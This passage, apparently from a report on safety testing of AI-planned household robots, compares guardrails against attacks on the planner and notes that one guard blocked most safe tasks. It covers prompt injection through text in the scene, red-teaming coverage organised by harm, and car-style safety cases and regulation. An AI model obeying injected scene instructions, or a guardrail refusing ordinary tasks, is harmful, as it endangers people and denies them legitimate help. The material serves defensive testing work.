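| Llama Guard, reads the instruction | 60.0% | 2.7% | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard, reads the plan | 55.6% | 21.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| RoboSafe, model-written rules for each action | 92.8% | 91.0% | 5.8% | 12.0% |

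RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but it intervened almost as often in safe tasks as in attacks. The robot completed 11.3% of safe tasks with RoboSafe and 64.8% without a guardrail. Llama Guard, when it read only the instruction, was much better than RoboSafe at telling attacks from safe tasks.

When Llama Guard was given the camera image as well as the plan, it intervened less often in both attacked runs (33.9%) and safe tasks (11.7%), and harm rose from 21.2% to 34.1%. The image should have helped it judge the context, but seems to have made it more lenient in general, perhaps because most of what the image showed was an ordinary home.

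All these harm rates may be lower than a determined attacker could achieve, because Wang and colleagues aimed their attacks at the planner or a stand-in for it and didn't adapt them to each guardrail.

### Why carmakers can separate safety from security

Carmakers assign accidents and attacks to different disciplines. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended function, covers harm that occurs although nothing is broken, for example because a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. It includes misuse that a maker can reasonably foresee but excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. Scenario-based testing supports ISO 21448. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts rate how severe an attack would be and how feasible it is, which can depend on the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker needs. They don't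 need to know how often attacks happen to make these ratings.

This separation works because the two kinds of danger mostly reach a car by different routes. A car meets bad weather and careless drivers on the road, while an attacker usually has to get into its software or network. The separation was never perfect, since a forged road sign reaches the car through the same camera as a real one, but a stranger on the pavement can't normally give the car an order.

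Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how callers could once control the telephone network by whistling into the phone, because voices and control commands shared a channel. Engineers solved the problem in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel. Language models can't easily copy that solution because, according to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, they have no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

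For robots, the defence depends on how the attacker gets in. A maker can protect the network connection and software updates with ordinary cybersecurity. Text in the scene is harder to defend against, but Liu and colleagues propose labelling each piece of information with its source and what that source may change. The robot could then learn about a room from a sign without taking a new task from it. Such labels can't help when the attacker is the owner or a guest with permission to give orders, because an honest and a hostile request to pour the kettle can have the same words, speaker and channel.

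Robot makers can have separate safety and security specialists, but both teams need to test the same set of instructions. The security team needs the safety team's scenes to find out where a request becomes dangerous. Safety tests should also include the security team's attacks, because a request that works for an attacker may also come from a child repeating something from a video.

### Covering consequences instead of prompts

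The strongest reply to the argument from adaptive attackers is that testers can list harms even if they can't list prompts. An attacker can word a request to crush someone's hand in endless ways, but the resulting harm is the same. Chatbot testers already organise their work by harm. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes one collection, S-Eval, that sorts risks into eight dimensions with more than 100 subtypes. For physical scenes, Lou and colleagues' platform sets a target mistake and then runs different attacks that try to cause it, which makes the attacks easier to compare.

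A robot tester could define each cell by a harm, a scene and an ability the robot would need. Eighteen harms, ten scenes and four abilities give 720 cells. Some are impossible, because a robot without an arm can't crush a hand. If half remain, the tester has 360 cells to attack, with no limit on the wording. Coverage would then be

*C*(effort) = (possible cells attacked with at least the stated effort) / (all possible cells),

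and the tester would report it together with

*S*(*k*) = the share of attacked cells in which harm occurred within *k* attempts.

Reports of attack effort should include the number of attempts, the time spent and what the attackers knew about the defence. In their survey, Liu and colleagues recommend reporting similar measures, which resemble the feasibility ratings in car cybersecurity. At 100 attempts per cell, the plan needs 36,000 in total. That many are easy to run when testing only a planner's text output, but at two minutes per rollout, one robot would need 50 days.

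This kind of coverage helps testers find gaps. Results varied widely between the tasks behind CAISI's average of 57%, and running an untrusted program was both easy to provoke and very harmful. A table organized by consequence shows engineers where to start. It stays meaningful after the maker updates the model if testers repeat the attacks.

A scenario cell may be unsafe even if testers haven't tried it or every attack they tried there failed. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. There may also be more real attackers than testers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading AI models and successfully attacked every model at least once. Some kinds of attack worked across many models and situations.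 Attacks that had succeeded against the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A robot tester should therefore try any successful attack in all the other cells, starting with attacks that have succeeded against well-defended systems.

The list of harms can also be incomplete. *RoboJailBench* has no category for fire, electric shock or poisoning, all of which Wang and colleagues include in their tests. Putting metal in a microwave would fit no obvious category, and neither would an attack described in the survey, in which the attacker freezes a robot when someone needs its help. Comparing several lists would close some gaps, but an attacker may still want to do something that none of them mentions.

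Coverage is much stronger where a safeguard limits the robot's movements regardless of the model's output, as with Barez's zones that an arm can't enter. Testers don't have to guess the prompt to test such a limit. They can send the controller every kind of movement command, including the worst ones, and vary the arm's speed and the person's position. These inputs have numerical ranges, so testers can again use the grids and searches from driving, and no prompt can produce a command outside the range that the hardware accepts. Ordinary cybersecurity must prevent an attacker from switching off the limit or deceiving the sensors that locate the person.

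This approach suits collisions, excessive force and crushing, but not deception or secret recording, which need no unusual movement. It only partly addresses the danger of hot tea. A speed limit reduces spills, but a robot can still pour tea slowly and gently onto someone's hand, and a safeguard can prevent that only if it recognises the tea, the mug and the hand.

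## From test results to a safety claim

After all these tests, a robot maker has coverage figures, a list of failures and a record of attacks, but still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to sell. Carmakers face the same decision, and UN and EU rules govern the evidence they must present.

### What a safety case contains

UN guidelines for validating automated driving combine five kinds of evidence, or pillars, which Op den Camp and de Gelder list as simulation, track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use. The first three are tests based on scenarios. The audit covers how the company manages safety, for example whether anyone follows up on the failures that testers find. Monitoring can reveal situations missing from the scenario database.

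The manufacturer brings this evidence together in a safety case. The case starts with a claim, usually that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, divides it into narrower claims, and links each one to evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains that makers of driver-assistance systems used to argue for safety by compiling the documents the standards required, but that this is no longer enough for automated driving.

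The right evidence depends on the requirement. Op den Camp and de Gelder take examples from the UN rules for lane-keeping systems. For a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can submit a table of pass-or-fail test results and explain how it chose the tests. The rule that a vehicle must not cause any foreseeable and preventable collision also needs an argument about which collisions are foreseeable and preventable. Where the rules only say that a vehicle should "aim to" drive steadily in its lane, the manufacturer describes how the vehicle behaves and the authority does spot checks. For a robot, a table of tests would suit a limit on contact force, while a requirement to "carry knives carefully" would need a description and spot checks.

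### The rules for cars in late 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their vehicles after sale. The vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rules as focused on outcomes and built around a safety case.

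The rules come in two versions because some countries, including the United States, have not joined the 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The version for members of that agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

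The EU has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, and they are more specific. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes a minimum set of scenarios, some with numerical limits. When another vehicle cuts in, an automated vehicle with seated, belted passengers must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above

TTC(min) = *v* / (2 × 6) + 0.1 + 0.3 / 2,

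where *v* is the speed difference in metres per second. The formula assumes that the vehicle reacts within 0.1 seconds, takes another 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, and then brakes at 6 m/s². In the earlier motorway example, with a speed difference of 25 km/h, the limit is 0.83 seconds. The gap of 12 m leaves 1.7 seconds, so a collision would break the rule. With a gap of less than 5.8 m, the rule would no longer require the vehicle to avoid one. Robot testers have no equivalent line between a preventable and an unpreventable contact with a hand.

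The regulation requires manufacturers to add their own scenarios for foreseeable critical situations in the vehicle's operational design domain, and to document how they generated them. It defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that with a human driver in comparable conditions. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as a possible target. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years with 100 vehicles driving continuously.

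The EU has also limited each maker to 1,500 registrations of these vehicles a year per type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets technical rules for automated parking, the first use for which the Commission considers it appropriate to lift the limit. The vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything on or crossing its path. Testers place the smallest object it must detect at eight locations, such as behind a bend on a ramp. Requiring the vehicle to avoid every collision is realistic because the domain is so narrow. A robot maker could likewise start with a few tasks in one kind of room.

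### Estimating the risk that remains

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. One way to estimate it is to add up the risks of individual scenarios:

*R* = sum of (exposure × probability of a crash × severity of the consequences).

Op den Camp and de Gelder favour this approach partly because politicians and the public can understand a single risk figure. The researchers compare this figure with a benchmark, such as the risk from human drivers or from an existing system.

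Another way is to start from the benchmark and work out how much driving the maker needs. Betschinske and colleagues explain this with an example from ISO 21448, in which an automatic emergency brake sometimes brakes for no reason and could cause a rear-end collision. If all drivers together cover *M* kilometres a year and have *A* rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is

*B* = *M* / *A*.

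With invented figures of 600 billion km and 300,000 collisions, *B* is 2 million km. A safety factor of 2 means that the system may brake needlessly at most once in 4 million km. To show this with 95% confidence, the maker needs 12 million km without any needless braking. This standard is stricter than it looks, because most needless braking doesn't cause a collision.

Makers of household robots cannot use either method yet. The sum needs exposure data, which robot databases lack. The benchmark needs a human injury rate, such as the number of burns per thousand cups of tea people hand over, which is also unavailable.

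### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo doesn't reduce its evidence to one number. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company uses to approve a new software version, and write that a fully quantitative sum of such different risks isn't currently achievable. The criteria include:

- how well the vehicle avoids collisions that others provoke, compared with a model of a sober driver who is watching the road
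- predicted collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers
- how often testers still discover new scenarios that could cause serious injury
- how often the vehicle stops where it shouldn't or gets stranded
- how difficult a cyberattack would be and how much harm it could do.

The people responsible for each method recommend targets before the evaluation starts. A committee of senior managers then reviews the results, and a safety board makes the decision. Usually no single criterion decides the outcome, although single events have blocked a release. The paper contains no numerical targets, so outsiders can judge the method but not how strictly Waymo applies it. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready.

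The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude driving in dense fog, introduce the version gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and divide the miles between cities. A cap limits the harm from a risk that nobody has measured precisely. Suppose a robot has completed 3,000 tasks in people's homes without injuring anyone, so its injury rate is probably below 0.1%. At 50 tasks a day each, ten robots would cause at most one injury every two days on average, while 1,000 robots could cause 50 a day. The same evidence might justify a closely supervised trial of ten robots but could never justify a fleet of 1,000.

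### What a robot maker faces

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, explains that some high-risk machinery needs an assessment by an outside body, while makers can assess lower-risk machinery themselves. The regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and machines whose behaviour evolves to stay within a defined task and movement space. These are design goals, and the regulation doesn't specify what share of scenarios to test or which hostile instructions to try.

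The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to add more detailed requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover risk management, monitoring after sale and resistance to inputs designed to mislead a model. Those rules could therefore lead to a duty to test robots with adversarial language.

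The new requirements may not apply to the model that most needs such tests. They cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, if the AI Act classifies it as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, a system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks, and systems intended only for convenience or user assistance don't qualify. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* lists two examples of AI that affects safety, an anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. A robot maker could therefore argue that the program that stops the arm near a person is a safety component, but the model that decides how to fetch the tea is not. The Machinery Regulation would still apply to the robot as a whole.

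Robot safety standards vary by type of robot. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. ISO has also been developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids. None of these appears to require scenario coverage or adversarial language tests. Robots that use the road could come under vehicle rules instead. UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

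A maker can still write a safety case without a prescribed method. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose one structure, using a care-home robot that checks on residents and brings them water. Before the robot moves, one layer of software checks its plan against the request and the home's rules. Another checks whether the current surroundings are within the operational design domain, which includes matters such as privacy and who may enter a room. A further layer monitors the movement itself. If the layers fail with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, then

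*P*(all three work) ≥ 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃).

The bound holds even if the failures are related. If three layers each work 99% of the time, it guarantees only that all three work at least 97% of the time. For a robot with 50 tasks a day, that allows an average of up to three failures every two days. Bensalem and colleagues also leave open how to estimate these probabilities from a robot's records, in which one event often depends on the one before.

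### A report format for a combined campaign

The format below is a proposal for reporting a combined test campaign. The entries are invented and continue the mug example.

| Line | Example entry | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Stated domain | Model version 3.1 on one type of arm; fetching objects up to 1 kg; seated adults; English | The results apply to this robot and these uses |
| Scenario source | Expert list and 200 hours of kitchen video; no frequencies | The tests include the hazards known from these sources |
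| Coverage by dimension | All pairs of scene values; all pairs of wording values; 5 runs per test | The testers tried these combinations |
| Search budget | 1,000 simulated runs, 40 failures of 6 kinds | These failures exist in simulation |
| Failure rule | Any contact with the hand, read from simulator data | "Failure" has the same meaning throughout |
| Recurrence on hardware | 14 of 20 failing scenes and 1 of 20 passing scenes failed on the real arm | Simulated failures are a useful guide to real ones |
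| Attack effort by consequence | 360 cells, 100 attempts each by attackers who knew the defences; harm in 9 cells | These attackers could cause these harms with this effort |

Readers need all the lines together because they can learn little from a count of forty failures without the search budget, or from a high coverage score if the domain leaves out children. The maker should also report how it scored runs in which the robot refused or stood still, and the error rates of any automated judge.

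One of the 20 scenes that passed in simulation failed on hardware. The true share of such failures could be almost 25%, so the maker can't treat the remaining simulated passes as safe.

No line in the table supports a claim about how often the robot will injure someone in use. To make that claim, the maker needs data from ordinary tasks in ordinary homes. Showing a rate below one injury in 100,000 tasks would take 300,000 tasks without an injury. Ten homes with 50 tasks a day each would take 600 days to reach that total, and the result would apply only to similar homes.

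The attack line doesn't show that the robot resists attack either, because other attackers may be more inventive. The maker can claim more about a limit on speed or force that it has tested directly. For harms that no such limit prevents, it can report how difficult the known attacks are, as Waymo does for cyberattacks, and keep looking for new ones.

High task success isn't evidence of safety. Khlaaf criticises AI developers for treating a system as safe because it does what they intended, when a system that meets its specification can still cause harm. For example, a robot that hands a child a knife on request completes its task but puts the child in danger.

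### What an update does to old results

A model update can invalidate much of this report. Khlaaf notes that hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software failures follow from the design. An update that introduces a fault therefore introduces it in every robot that receives the update. The retraining by Zhao and colleagues, for example, made π0-FAST worse at its default tasks.

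After a model update, the maker can reuse the scenario list, the failure rule, any exposure data and the attacks. It can also keep its results for a force limit if the update doesn't change the controller that enforces it. It has to repeat the coverage runs, hardware comparisons and attacks, because the earlier results describe the old model. It also has to search for weaknesses that the update may have introduced.

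Waymo compares each release with earlier ones and uses data from old versions only where that data is still relevant to the new release's behaviour. Robot testers can run the old and new versions of a model in the same scenes. Suppose that in 500 scenes, 20 fail only with the old model and 8 fail only with the new one. The new model has 12 fewer failures, but its 8 new failures could include a burn, while the old model's 20 were dropped spoons. Because a VLA model can fail once by chance, testers should run those 8 scenes several more times with both versions, then investigate any that keep failing before they release the new model.

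If a robot's planner runs on another company's servers, the planner may be updated even when the robot's maker changes nothing. The maker should fix the model version by contract, record that version with every test result, and repeat the tests before switching. It also has to continue monitoring after the switch. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe CERTAIN, a European project running until 2028 that is developing methods for this in cars, including those that receive software updates over the air.
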